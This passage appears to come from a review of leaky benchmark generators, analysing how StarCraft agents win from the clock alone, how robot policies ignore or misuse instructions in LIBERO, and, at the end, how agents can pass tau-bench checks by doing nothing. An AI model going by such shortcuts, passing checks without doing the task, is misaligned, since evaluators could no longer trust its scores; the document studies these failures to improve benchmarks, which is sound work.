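In *Zork I*, a given paragraph almost always calls for the same command, so recognising the paragraph is enough. In MESSENGER and RTFM, the same picture can call for different actions, so an agent needs the text. This suggests a rule for designing generators: the same observation must occur with different goals. If a wrong choice ends the episode, the rule has a simple form. Let *x* be what the agent can see with the mask and *g* the goal. The best possible success rate is the average over all scenes of

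max over *g* of P(*g* | *x*).

If every scene occurs equally often with each of *n* goals, the result is the chance level, 1/*n*. If the generator pairs each scene with only one goal, the result is 100%, however many goals it uses overall. In the leaky four-door task, the result is 70%.

The rule works only if several conditions hold. The goals must require different actions, because an agent can ignore the instruction if one route satisfies every goal. The goals must also be about equally common in each scene, a condition the MESSENGER training games seem not to meet. Nothing the agent sees later in the episode can reveal the goal. For example, if enemies always chased the player, an agent without the manual could identify them by waiting to see who approached.

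A designer can meet most of these conditions by building each level once and using it with every goal that makes sense there. Shelton and colleagues apply the same idea to questions in their paired Minecraft environments, and some robot suites use one scene for many goals.

For MESSENGER, this would mean training on all six role assignments of each set of three characters and reserving entire sets for the test. The test games would then contain no new pairing of character and role, such as the dog as goal, so they would be weaker evidence of whether an agent can apply a familiar word in an unfamiliar role. A designer who needs that evidence could keep the original test games for that evaluation and train on a balanced generator for everything else, using separate agents for the two purposes.

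Balance does not stop an agent from using the text as a label, as txt2π seems to have done. The hashed agent, which receives a code in place of each sentence, is a useful control for this. Hanjie and colleagues reserved 1,226 of their 5,316 sentences for the test games, so a hashed agent could memorise the training manuals but would see only unknown codes in the test. If it still scored above chance there, the cue would have to lie outside the words.

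## StarCraft battles won by policies that see only the clock

A designer can vary the goals in a maze or a text game, but the goal of a battle game is always to win, so the designer has to vary the battles instead. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), for years perhaps the most popular test bed for teams of learning agents, barely varied its battles. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) showed that agents could win many of them while seeing little more than the current timestep.

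### Fixed armies in fixed places

The SMAC benchmark uses only the battles from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight with them. Each unit in the learning army is a separate agent that sees only its surroundings and cannot send messages. The game's built-in program controls the enemy with hand-written rules. All the agents receive the same reward, and researchers report the share of battles won.

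SMAC has 14 maps, most of them named for the units involved. In 2s3z, two stalkers (which shoot) and three zealots (which fight at close range) face an identical army. In 5m_vs_6m, five marines face six. Some maps need a particular tactic. In 3s_vs_5z, three stalkers have to retreat from five zealots and shoot them as they follow, which players call kiting. In corridor, six zealots have to block a narrow passage so that 24 small, fast zerglings cannot surround them.

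These skills may require less attention to the battle than they seem to, because every battle on a map begins with the same units in almost the same places. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) plots what the units saw during the first five steps of 1,000 battles on two maps, with every unit acting at random. The opening observations were very similar to one another and easy to tell apart from later ones.

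### Why a script can be enough

If a battle always starts the same way and the rules of the game are deterministic, some optimal policy needs only the time step and the agent's identity. A team could replay the actions that an optimal policy took in an earlier battle, as in the deterministic Atari games. The identity matters because two marines may have to do different things at the same moment. The Brute was built to search for such a sequence of actions, whereas Ellis and colleagues asked whether standard learning algorithms would find one when the agents' observations were removed.

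A winning script also undermines one of SMAC's main purposes, which is to study how a team copes when each member sees only part of the situation, because no member needs to see anything to follow a script.

An exact replay requires full determinism, but Ellis and colleagues claim only that many SMAC maps are close to deterministic. Each map has to be tested to see whether the remaining variation is enough to break a script.

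### Two learning algorithms without observations

The experiment used MAPPO and QMIX, two of the strongest algorithms on SMAC. MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, adjusts the probability of each agent's actions using a critic that sees the whole battle. QMIX learns a value for each action of each agent and combines these into one value for the team. The team value never falls when an individual value rises, so the team gets the best combination when each agent picks its own highest-valued action.

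Both algorithms can use the state of the whole battle during training, but afterwards each agent has to act on its own observations. The open-loop agents received only the time step and their own agent number, while the comparison agents received the usual observations plus the time step. Both groups had the state of the whole battle available during training. Ellis and colleagues repeated each training run with three random seeds, which is few by the standards discussed earlier.

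Overall, the open-loop agents did significantly worse than agents with observations, but the difference varied between maps. On bane_vs_bane, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and 2s3z, open-loop MAPPO was indistinguishable from MAPPO with observations. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, it did much worse than MAPPO with observations but still won often. On corridor and 2c_vs_64zg, it learned nothing, although MAPPO with observations learned both maps.

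Ellis and colleagues then trained open-loop QMIX on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved, and it did well on 2c_vs_64zg, where two colossi (large walking machines) face 64 zerglings. A researcher who had run only MAPPO would have concluded that the colossi needed to see the zerglings, a false negative caused by the learning algorithm and not by the map.

A researcher could not have predicted from the full agents' scores that MAPPO would be the worse detector without observations. Phan and colleagues tested both algorithms with observations on the same map, using different code and 2 million training steps, and MAPPO won 90.2% of battles while QMIX won about 59%. One possible reason QMIX was the better detector is that it stores its last 5,000 episodes and trains on them repeatedly, so a rare lucky win can go on influencing it. MAPPO discards its data soon after using it.

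If a map counts as leaky when either algorithm learns a good open-loop policy on it, all but four maps are leaky: 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

These four failures show only that training did not find a winning script, and one may still exist. A researcher could check this easily by replaying the recorded actions of a winning team. If the replay won regularly, a winning script would exist whether or not MAPPO or QMIX could find it. If it lost, a script that allowed for small variations might still work.

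### The list of available actions

The open-loop agents had one more source of information. At every step, SMAC lists the actions available to each unit, including an attack on an enemy only if that enemy is within shooting range. Ellis and colleagues gave this list to all the agents, including the open-loop ones.

Learning code commonly uses the list of available actions to rule out impossible ones after the network has scored them all, so even a fixed ranking of actions can respond to the battle. Suppose at step 20 the network ranks attacking enemy 1 first, attacking enemy 2 second, and moving right third. A unit with enemy 1 in range attacks it, a unit that can reach only enemy 2 attacks that one, and a unit with no enemy in range moves right. If enemy 1 dies, attacking it drops off the list and its attackers turn to enemy 2. The army therefore concentrates its fire, one of the skills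 SMAC is supposed to test, even though no network observes the enemies.

The agents were therefore not strictly open-loop. In Room-to-Room, the list of available moves helped blind agents in a similar way by revealing walls. The StarCraft agents still won battles while seeing almost none of the observation, but it is unclear how many of those wins depended on their list of available actions. A stricter test would withhold the list and treat an impossible action as doing nothing.

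### Predicting a trained agent's values from the clock

Ellis and colleagues also measured how repetitive the battles were by trying to predict a trained team's values from masked features:

1. Train three QMIX teams on each map with full observations.
2. Let each team play 8,192 battles for training data and 4,096 for validation, and record the values it computes along the way.
3. Replace chosen features with zeros in both the units' observations and the central state.
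4. Train a new network of the same design to predict the recorded values from what remains.
5. Divide its root-mean-square error by the average value.

If every battle unfolds the same way, the value at step 20 is always the same, and the new network only needs to know the step to predict it. With every feature masked, the error was 5% to 10% of the average value for most of an episode and peaked at about 15%. Training the new network on the masked features avoids the ambiguity of masking inputs only at test time. This takes a lot of compute, about 1,500 GPU hours for all the masks together.

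Even a network that sees every feature makes some error, so the gap between the two errors is more informative than either error alone. The table shows each error as a percentage of the average value and the gap in percentage points. Because of rounding, the gap may differ slightly from the difference between the errors shown.

| Map | Did an open-loop agent learn? | Everything masked | Nothing masked | Gap |
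|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27m_vs_30m | Yes, with both algorithms | 5.1 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 8m_vs_9m | Yes, with both algorithms | 6.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| corridor | No | 7.8 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | No | 8.7 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | Yes, with QMIX only | 7.2 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | No | 12 | 5.2 | 7 |
| 5m_vs_6m | No | 21 | 14 | 7.3 |

The two tests mostly agree, and the largest gaps are on two maps where no open-loop agent learned. The exceptions are corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, which have smaller gaps than 2c_vs_64zg, where open-loop QMIX did well. Their battles seem to be at least as repetitive as those on 2c_vs_64zg, so the open-loop failures on them may be two more false negatives. Both maps are also hard to learn with observations. In Phan and colleagues' tests, the best of six algorithms won only about a fifth of the battles on 3s5z_vs_3s6z after 2 million steps. The evidence that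 an agent needs its observations is stronger for 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

Predictable values do not prove that a script would win. The best action may be worth only slightly more than the second best, so a network that predicts the team's value to within 5% could still choose the wrong action.

Conversely, a feature can help an agent estimate how well a battle is going without being necessary for choosing the next move. On 2c_vs_64zg, masking only the enemies' health raised the error from 1.8% to 5.5%, while masking everything about the other colossus left it at 1.9%. The trained team's values clearly depended on the enemies' health, yet open-loop QMIX did well without seeing it. Masking everything made the error four times as large, which also weakens Ellis and colleagues' reading that the observations hardly inform the values.

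### A new army for every battle

SMACv2, the repaired generator, makes three changes:

- **Random teams.** The generator draws each unit's type with fixed probabilities from three types belonging to one of the game's three races. Both armies get the same types, and on uneven maps the enemy also gets extra units from the same distribution.
- **Random positions.** In some battles, the learning army starts at random places on one side and the enemy starts in the mirror-image positions. In others, the learning army starts in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals.
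- **True ranges.** SMAC gave every type of unit the same sight range and the same range for choosing an attack. SMACv2 uses the ranges from the game itself, with a minimum attack range of 2 because units that fight at close range were otherwise too hard to control.

For each race there are battles of 5, 10 and 20 units a side, along with battles of 10 against 11 and 20 against 23. An agent that sees only the clock no longer knows what kind of unit it controls. Five units of three possible types can be assigned in 3⁵, or 243, ways, even before the positions vary, and the best script would have to be a compromise between all of them.

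In the retest, open-loop MAPPO trained for 10 million steps with three seeds and learned no good policy on any map, including those where MAPPO and QMIX with observations won often. Ellis and colleagues call this strong evidence that they have solved the problem. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the retest used the algorithm that had failed to find the open-loop solution to 2c_vs_64zg and did not include open-loop QMIX. An open-loop failure is also weak evidence on the 20 against 23 maps, where even the full agents rarely won. The best reason to trust the conclusion is that the generator produces so many different battles that a fixed script is very unlikely to suit them.

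Ellis and colleagues also repeated the value predictions on the battles of five against five. The gap between masking everything and masking nothing was at least 12 percentage points, compared with at most about 7 on the old maps. Part of the increase may reflect weaker teams, because values vary more for a team that wins only some battles than for one that nearly always wins, even if every battle starts in the same way. Still, the result is consistent with the retest, and it comes from QMIX, so the evidence for the repair does not rest on MAPPO alone.

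In further experiments, Ellis and colleagues found that the random unit types and random positions together make the new battles harder. This suggests varying both when repairing a similar generator.

### When only one unit can see the enemy

Random starts force agents to look at the battle but not to depend on one another. On the original maps, units can see farther than they can shoot and the armies start close together, so each unit sees most of what it needs. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent sees something that matters to another agent's decisions but that the other can neither see nor infer.

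The extended partial observability challenge from Ellis and colleagues limits which units can see each enemy. The first unit to see an enemy can see it normally from then on. Every other unit gets one random draw, with probability *p* of being able to see that enemy. If the draw fails, the enemy stays invisible to that unit for the rest of the battle, even at close range. Ellis and colleagues recommend *p* = 0, so that only the first unit to see an enemy can see it. The challenge has three maps, one for each race, with six agents against five enemies. The extra agent makes the battles easier, so that basic fighting skills matter less to the result.

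This challenge also removes the list of available actions, and an impossible attack counts as doing nothing. When Ellis and colleagues left the list in, it largely cancelled the effect of hiding the enemies, and agents did almost as well at *p* = 0 as at *p* = 1, where every unit can see every enemy in range. They suggest that agents learned to favour attacks heavily, because the game would carry out only the possible ones. This is the fixed order of preference described above, and this result is the best evidence that the same list helped the open-loop agents on the original maps.

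Without the list, agents nearly solved some maps at *p* = 1 but struggled to reach even a modest win rate at *p* = 0, and they did little better at *p* = 0.5. This comparison works like a restricted-input test, and the result is desirable because removing the information lowers the score. It does not show how much of the loss a team could recover. The units cannot send messages, so they would have to signal through their movements, and nobody knows how well the best team could do that.

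### Adding noise to the old maps

Phan and colleagues made a different repair, MessySMAC, which keeps the original maps but adds two adjustable kinds of randomness. Each measured value in an observation changes sign with a set probability, 15% in the main experiments. Each battle also begins with a set number of random steps, 10 in the main experiments, during which the enemy may already attack. Researchers can compare results on the same map with and without the randomness, which is an advantage over SMACv2.

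Only the random opening steps affect an open-loop agent. It ignores its observations, so changing their signs cannot hurt it, and may even make a script more attractive by making the observations less useful. A designer who wants to remove the clock as a cue should therefore rely on the opening steps. When Phan and colleagues plotted the observations again with 10 random steps, the time step no longer separated them as clearly. The full agents' win rates also fell as the number of random steps increased. Neither result measures how often a script could win. Ten random steps may move the units only a short distance, and a script that tolerated small shifts might still win. Training open-loop MAPPO and QMIX on these maps would test this directly.

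Phan and colleagues also give a reason a repetitive benchmark can mislead researchers about algorithms. Many methods that succeeded on SMAC learn value estimates from the true state of the battle, which the agents cannot see. A small game called Dec-Tiger shows the weakness of this approach. Two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. In each of up to four turns, each agent can listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time, or open a door, which ends the game. They gain 20 points if both open the safe door, lose 50 if both open the tiger's door, and lose more than 50 if they open different doors.

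The best possible average is 4.8. A pair of agents that ignored what they heard would average (20 − 50)/2 = −15 by immediately opening the same door, or −8 by listening four times and never opening a door. The chance level is therefore −8. The methods that learned from the true state averaged about −15. They had learned to open a door immediately, because in training the value of opening the safe door was 20 regardless of what the agents had heard. Phan and colleagues' method, AERIAL, learns from the agents' memories instead of the true state and averaged about 0. They suggest that SMAC's lack of randomness is one reason the state-based methods had looked so successful there.

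### The original maps in 2026

Some researchers still use the original maps. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) cites the SMACv2 paper but reports win rates on the original SMAC. Its method lets agents send messages and choose their actions in turn, and after limited training its win rate was 13 to 15 percentage points higher than that of an earlier communication method.

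One explanation for gains from communication is that individual agents lack information. A proven lower bound on the benefit of communication depends on how much the full state reveals about an agent's best action beyond what the agent's own observation reveals. The bound is positive only if this quantity exceeds a fixed threshold. On a map where every battle unfolds in the same way, an agent that counts its steps can already know its best action, so the quantity is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any benefit.

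The improvement on SMAC may therefore come from something else, such as faster learning or better coordination from choosing actions in turn. Amoh and colleagues also removed parts of their method on 3s_vs_5z, and the win rate fell by 12.0%, 9.1% or 5.4%, depending on the part. They report the same three figures for a simulated hospital, so one set may be a copying mistake. On 3s_vs_5z, the network that saw only the clock in Ellis and colleagues' experiment predicted the trained team's values to within 3.7%, the smallest error on any of the maps listed above. Hidden information about the battle is therefore unlikely to explain a large benefit on that map. Running the method on the maps with hidden enemies would test the claim about communication more directly.

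## Robot manipulation with the instruction removed

A robot arm at a cluttered table can usually do several things, and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" tells it which one to do. If the arm does the right thing without the instruction, something else in the scene has revealed the task. Several groups have tested for this in vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training, in which a model pretrained on images and text learns by imitation from recorded demonstrations. The most relevant models here are π0 and its successor π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and the open-source OpenVLA, including OpenVLA-OFT, a variant with a different fine-tuning recipe.

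Most of the tests use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten fixed tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to notice. LIBERO is therefore a very narrow task generator. Since the policies learn by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, the tests are only an analogue of the reinforcement-learning case, like the tests on the blind navigators that imitated a planner.

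### What each scene gives away

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) uses LIBERO's task files to work out how much each suite depends on language. The table summarises its results and adds the best score possible without the instruction. As with text games, this score is the share of the most common goal in each scene, averaged over all scenes. This calculation assumes that the arm has time for only one task per episode and that all ten tasks are equally common.

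| Suite | How the ten tasks differ | Best score without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Same scene and objects, ten different goals | 10% |
| Spatial | Always a bowl onto a plate, with two identical bowls in ten arrangements | 100% |
| Object | Ten scenes, each with one particular item to put in a basket | 100% |
| Long | Nine scenes, eight of which have only one task | 90% |

The 90% figure for Long is also based on the assumption that the two tasks in the ninth scene start from similar arrangements, so that the arm has to guess between them.

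Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the same idea in terms of information. Let *v* be the image, ℓ the instruction and *a* the action. Then

I(ℓ; *a* | *v*) ≤ H(ℓ | *v*).

The left side measures how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other once the image is known, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction remains. In the Goal suite, ten equally likely instructions leave log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty. In Long, a fifth of the episodes leave one bit, so the average is 0.2 bits. In the other two suites, the uncertainty is about zero. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) also cites very low uncertainty in LIBERO's training data as the reason policies ignore changes to their instructions.

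Lian and colleagues conclude that, in theory, such data prevent a model from learning to depend on language beyond what the image already provides. But the bound shows only that a policy does not need the instruction to fit the demonstrations. When the image and the instruction carry the same information, a policy can fit the demonstrations using either.

### Blank instructions and nonsense

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found that rewording the instructions hurt most policies less than moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose. The policies may have either understood language well or ignored it, so Fei and colleagues tested trained policies with an empty instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite, which is evidence that it ignored the instructions.

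In their text, they report a significant drop only on the Long suite and attribute it to long tasks needing more guidance. This is hard to reconcile with how the suites are built, since the scene nearly always determines the task in Long but never in Goal. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, instead report that the policy in the same experiment lost most of its success on Goal. The later experiments described below match Xie and Alanwar's account.

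Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd". The arm still reached for the salad dressing and tried to put it in the basket, with almost the same movements as before. From this, Zhou and colleagues infer that the policy is largely insensitive to the meaning of language. But the example is a single task of the Object type, where the scene alone is enough to identify the goal. The policy did not need the instruction there, and the example cannot show what it would do where one scene has ten goals.

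Zhan and colleagues tested all four suites. The table gives success rates in percent for policies trained with normal instructions and tested with the original instruction, an empty one, or the words "do something".

| Policy and instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, original | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 |
| π0, blank | 29.8 | 41.2 | 4.6 | 25.2 |
| π0, "do something" | 29.2 | 43.4 | 2.2 | 30.2 |
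| π0.5, original | 95.4 | 98.4 | 97.2 | 89.6 |
| π0.5, blank | 65.0 | 51.8 | 11.4 | 72.0 |
| π0.5, "do something" | 47.8 | 56.2 | 10.8 | 72.8 |

Goal has the lowest score in every row without a proper instruction, as expected from its construction. Scores on the other suites also fall a long way, even though their scenes nearly always reveal the task. With "do something" as the instruction, π0 loses 55 points on Object and 68 on Spatial. Someone who had only these figures might conclude that Object and Spatial test language.

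A policy that always performed the same one of Goal's ten tasks, whatever the instruction, would succeed in 10% of episodes. π0 succeeded in only 2.2%, so it often completed none of the ten tasks. Its training data probably contained no instruction like "do something", and the unfamiliar input seems to have disrupted its movements as well as hiding the goal.

### What retraining adds

Lian and colleagues avoided this problem by training a policy from scratch on images alone. They used one network for all four suites and compared it with the same kind of network trained with instructions.

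| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with instructions | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 |
| Trained and tested without | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |

Without instructions, the policy scores close to the best possible for such a policy on three suites: 99.6% out of 100% on Object, 9.8% out of 10% on Goal, and 86.0% out of about 90% on Long. On Spatial, it scores 7.6 points lower than the policy with instructions. If each score comes from 500 episodes, the usual number for LIBERO, that gap is about five standard errors. The instruction therefore helped somewhat on Spatial, perhaps because some of the ten arrangements look alike.

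*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports nearly the same pattern for a different policy. Removing the instruction cut its success on the Goal suite from 95.8% to 9.2% and lowered it by at most 11.2 points on any other suite. The paper explains that a policy without the instruction can only learn an average of the demonstrated actions, weighted by how likely each task is in that scene. Where the ten tasks are equally likely, the policy in effect picks one at random.

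The network of Lian and colleagues differs from π0 in more than its training data, so the previous table doesn't isolate the effect of training. Zhan and colleagues' own results allow a closer comparison. Their steering method computes the arm's movement with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference, so it has no effect when the instruction is blank. Yet with blank instructions, the version of π0 prepared for steering scored 77.4% on Spatial, 95.4% on Object and 74.0% on Long, compared with 29.8%, 41.2% and 25.2% for the ordinary π0. The improvement must come from the training, which presumably included some blank instructions. The score on Goal was still only 6.8%, so even once blank instructions were familiar, π0 could do without the instruction only when the scene gave it enough information.

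Results from Zhan and colleagues suggest that, on most suites, their steered policies respond to a vague instruction by falling back on the most familiar action. When told to "do something", the steered π0 completed the scene's usual task in 96.2% of Object episodes, more than twice as often as the ordinary π0. Zhan and colleagues warn instead that the steered policies may hesitate, which they present as safer.

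Masking the instruction at test time is therefore a one-sided check on the generator. A trained policy that receives a blank instruction is itself an instruction-blind policy, so its score is again only a lower limit on what such policies can achieve. OpenVLA-OFT's success on Object with no instruction proves, without any retraining, that the scene reveals the task. π0's score of 41.2% proves much less, because retrained policies reached nearly 100%. A designer can try the blank instruction first, since it requires only a test run, and train a new policy if the score is low.

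### When a redundant instruction is a leak

People who collect robot data usually repeat one task many times in a fixed scene. Lian and colleagues give the example of a cabinet whose presence nearly always means the task is "open the cabinet". Such data accurately reflect the conditions in which some robots work. An arm that only ever unloads one conveyor belt doesn't need an instruction, so succeeding with a blank one isn't a fault.

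*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* describes RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark in which each scene identifies its task. Removing the language instruction raised the success rate by about 2.7 points. The instruction added nothing, and removing it may have made learning slightly easier.

The same redundancy is a leak if the score is supposed to show that a robot follows instructions, as it clearly is in the Spatial suite. A typical instruction there asks for the bowl next to the cookie box, and serves only to tell two identical bowls apart. A control generator would keep each arrangement but pick the target bowl at random, which would limit an instruction-blind policy with one try to 50%. The policy that Lian and colleagues retrained scored 90.2%, about 40 points above that chance level. In Goal, chance is 10%, and the policy did no better than chance.

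*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) audited five benchmarks for four weaknesses, including whether a policy can solve the tasks by a shortcut. LIBERO and CALVIN failed several of the checks. RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 failed fewer, although recent papers cite them much less often as evidence of progress. Doing better in the audit does not mean that language matters in a benchmark, as the RoboTwin result shows. Similarly, on 24 RoboCasa tasks, Lian and colleagues' policy without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of episodes and the one with instructions in 47.8%.

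Varied scenes do not necessarily solve the problem either. Lian and colleagues trained on two large collections of real robot recordings, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, and compared the action loss, which measures how far predicted movements are from demonstrated ones. It was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these losses comparable, but the first is more than 60% larger. Action loss is also weak evidence of whether an arm would finish its task, just as predictable values in StarCraft did not prove that a script would win.

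Lian and colleagues then ran the policy without instructions in SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes that look different from the recordings, and it almost never succeeded. A policy with instructions, built on the same software, averaged 55.2%. They take the failure as their main evidence of a visual shortcut. It shows that whatever the first policy had learned to recognise in the recordings did not carry over, but not that the policy with instructions had relied on the same thing. That policy's much higher score suggests that it did so only partly, if at all.

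### Swapping the instruction

The retrained policy shows that a cue exists, but not whether the full policy depends on it. Finding that out requires testing the full policy. A blank instruction is a poor test because the unfamiliar input disrupts the policy. An instruction from another task avoids this problem because it was in the policy's training data. Elazar and colleagues use swapped premises in the same way.

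Xie and Alanwar ran this test on OpenVLA-OFT over 21,350 episodes. The procedure was:

1. Place the objects as they are at the start of one task.
2. Give the policy the instruction of a different task that is possible in the same scene.
3. Let the policy act, then check the success conditions of every task to see which one it completed.
4. Repeat with progressively worse versions of the instruction, from a paraphrase down to gibberish and an empty string.

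In the Goal suite, the policy did what the new instruction asked in 97% of episodes. It did so in 74% when it received only the content words, and in 67% when some words were missing at random. With gibberish or no instruction, it did the right task in 10% to 13% of episodes, because it defaulted to one task, such as turning on the stove, which was occasionally correct.

In the Object suite, even when the instruction clearly named another object in plain view, the policy completed the scene's usual task in 97% to 100% of episodes and the instructed task in at most 1%. A single policy trained on all four suites behaved the same way, following 98% of swapped instructions in Goal and none in Object. Whether a policy follows language therefore depends on the setting as well as the model.

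π0.5 behaved differently over 5,400 episodes of the same test. In Goal it also obeyed the swapped instruction 97% of the time. In Object it completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. It therefore used the redundant instruction to some extent, although the bound on information allows a policy to do without it. The scenes and demonstrations give the task away to both policies equally, and only OpenVLA-OFT relies on the scene completely.

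In the Object suite, swapping instructions pairs familiar sentences with familiar scenes in unfamiliar combinations. The 42% of episodes in which π0.5 completed neither task could therefore reflect a conflict between the instruction and the scene, or a policy that does badly in any new situation.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) turns the same idea into a benchmark, LIBERO-CF. It keeps LIBERO's scenes and gives instructions that are possible there but rare or absent in training. Its four groups of tasks involve objects that were only part of the background, different objects, longer tasks with new targets, and objects that the policy has never seen. It records how often the gripper touches the requested object as well as how often the robot completes the task. This separates a robot that followed the instruction but dropped the object from one that went for something else.

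Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, ran π0.5 on three of the four groups. They counted a reach when the gripper first closed on the requested object, or first touched it in tasks without grasping.

| LIBERO-CF tasks | Reached the requested object | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Background objects | 30.3% | 24.7% |
| Different objects | 7.4% | 5.6% |
| Unseen objects | 15.5% | 6.5% |

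The same policy succeeds in 96.7% of ordinary LIBERO episodes. In the table, it failed mostly because the arm rarely went to the right object. With unseen objects, it also had trouble with handling, completing the task less than half as often as it reached the object.

### A cue that the policy did not learn

Xie and Alanwar also planted a leak. They fine-tuned OpenVLA's base model twice on the Goal demonstrations, once with a small coloured square painted in the corner of every training image and once without. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour. If a policy simply adopts whatever predicts the task, the one trained with the squares should have learned to use the colour and ignore the instruction.

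The policy did not rely on the square. When the square and the instruction indicated different tasks, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a control policy that had never seen a square. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy completed the task indicated by the square in only 7% to 8% of episodes, compared with 3% to 6% for the control. Removing the square or changing its colour shifted results by at most 5 points.

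Xie and Alanwar suggest that because the base model could already connect sentences with actions, the instruction soon explained the demonstrations and left little for the square to explain. In the Object suite, the policy relies on the layout instead, possibly because the vision network already represents it well. This is a plausible account of one pair of training runs. Both runs adjusted only a small part of the network, for 15,005 steps, and longer training or a different starting model might have given the square more influence.

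The planted square separates the two questions more clearly than any natural example. The leak exists because each of the ten colours identifies one of the ten tasks. A policy trained on these images without instructions could presumably learn to use the square, its only cue to the task, although Xie and Alanwar did not train one. The finished policy scored near chance with its instruction masked, so a designer who relied on that test would have passed a generator with an obvious leak.

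### The instruction as an address

A policy that follows swapped instructions may still not be looking for the object they name. In LIBERO each object starts in nearly the same place in every demonstration, so a policy can also infer where to reach from an instruction that names the butter. To distinguish finding the object from reaching for its usual location, Zhang and colleagues used two changes that LIBERO-PRO introduced. One swaps the requested object with another while keeping the instruction, and the other keeps the scene but asks for a different object in it. They tested six policies on five tasks from the Object suite and recorded where the gripper first closed.

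When the requested object had moved, five of the six policies almost always reached for its old place, where something else now stood. π0.5 usually did the same but found the object in 42 of 200 episodes. When the instruction named a different object, OpenVLA-OFT and two others went to the target location from the scene's original task, as Xie and Alanwar's results would suggest. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5 instead went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scene.

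Zhang and colleagues call the first habit a scene shortcut and the second an instruction shortcut. The second resembles txt2π's apparent use of the MESSENGER manual as a label for a familiar game. It may also explain part of the 42% of swapped episodes in which π0.5 completed neither task, because the location it had learned for the requested object could hold something else in that scene. The instruction shortcut could also explain the 97% rate of following instructions in the Goal suite, where the scene never changes and a policy could treat each sentence as a code for one stored movement.

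To learn why π0.5 sometimes succeeded, Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of the network's attention, the mechanism by which one part of the input draws on another. The instruction can influence the arm through the image, by marking the named object there, or directly. A stricter count, which excluded cases where a shortcut might have led to the right object by luck, gave 29 successful reaches out of 200. Blocking the route through the image reduced this count to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

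Both blocks mask the policy at test time, so they call for the same caution as a blank instruction. The fall to 0 could partly reflect general damage to the network. The rise to 64 is harder to attribute to damage, which would rarely improve an arm's aim, and in the original scenes the policy without the direct route still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. π0.5 can apparently find a moved object, but the position it memorized often overrides the image. Strengthening the route through the image and subtracting the direct one while the policy runs raised task success with moved objects in the Object suite from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining.

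Removing the instruction cannot expose this second cue, because the cue is in the instruction. The matching restricted baseline would receive only the instruction and the arm's joint positions, without camera images. Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with black at test time, and success fell to almost zero across the policies. They conclude that the policies rely strongly on vision. However, the black images were as unfamiliar as π0's blank instructions, so the result is weak evidence of what a policy trained without cameras could do. None of these studies trained such a policy. It might complete some of the tasks, because the objects hardly move between episodes, although small errors in position could still ruin its grasps.

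A designer who wants robots to follow instructions therefore has to pair each scene with several possible instructions, as MESSENGER and LIBERO's Goal suite do, and put the object in several places for each instruction, which the Goal suite does not do. Methods that change only the policy, such as the steering of Zhan and colleagues or the correction for moved objects, leave the data unchanged, so the next policy trained on it can learn the same shortcuts.

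## Language-model agents that do nothing or see no task

An agent built on a large language model receives a task in words and carries it out with software tools, for example by changing a flight booking or editing files on a simulated computer. Lian and colleagues trained a second robot policy without instructions, but few could afford to do the same for a language-model agent, because most of its training happens before it is given any generated tasks. Designers therefore usually run the test by giving the same pretrained model less information, which is a form of test-time masking.

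Two useful baselines are the do-nothing agent, which stops immediately, and the task-blind agent, which keeps its tools and environment but isn't told its task, like the goal-blind agent in the four-door task. The do-nothing agent is an open-loop agent with an empty script. Since any agent can stop immediately, its score is a lower bound on V(G, m) under every mask.

### Passing by doing nothing

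τ-bench is a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has a set of company rules and tools that read and change a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct final state. For some tasks, it also looks for a required piece of text in the agent's replies.

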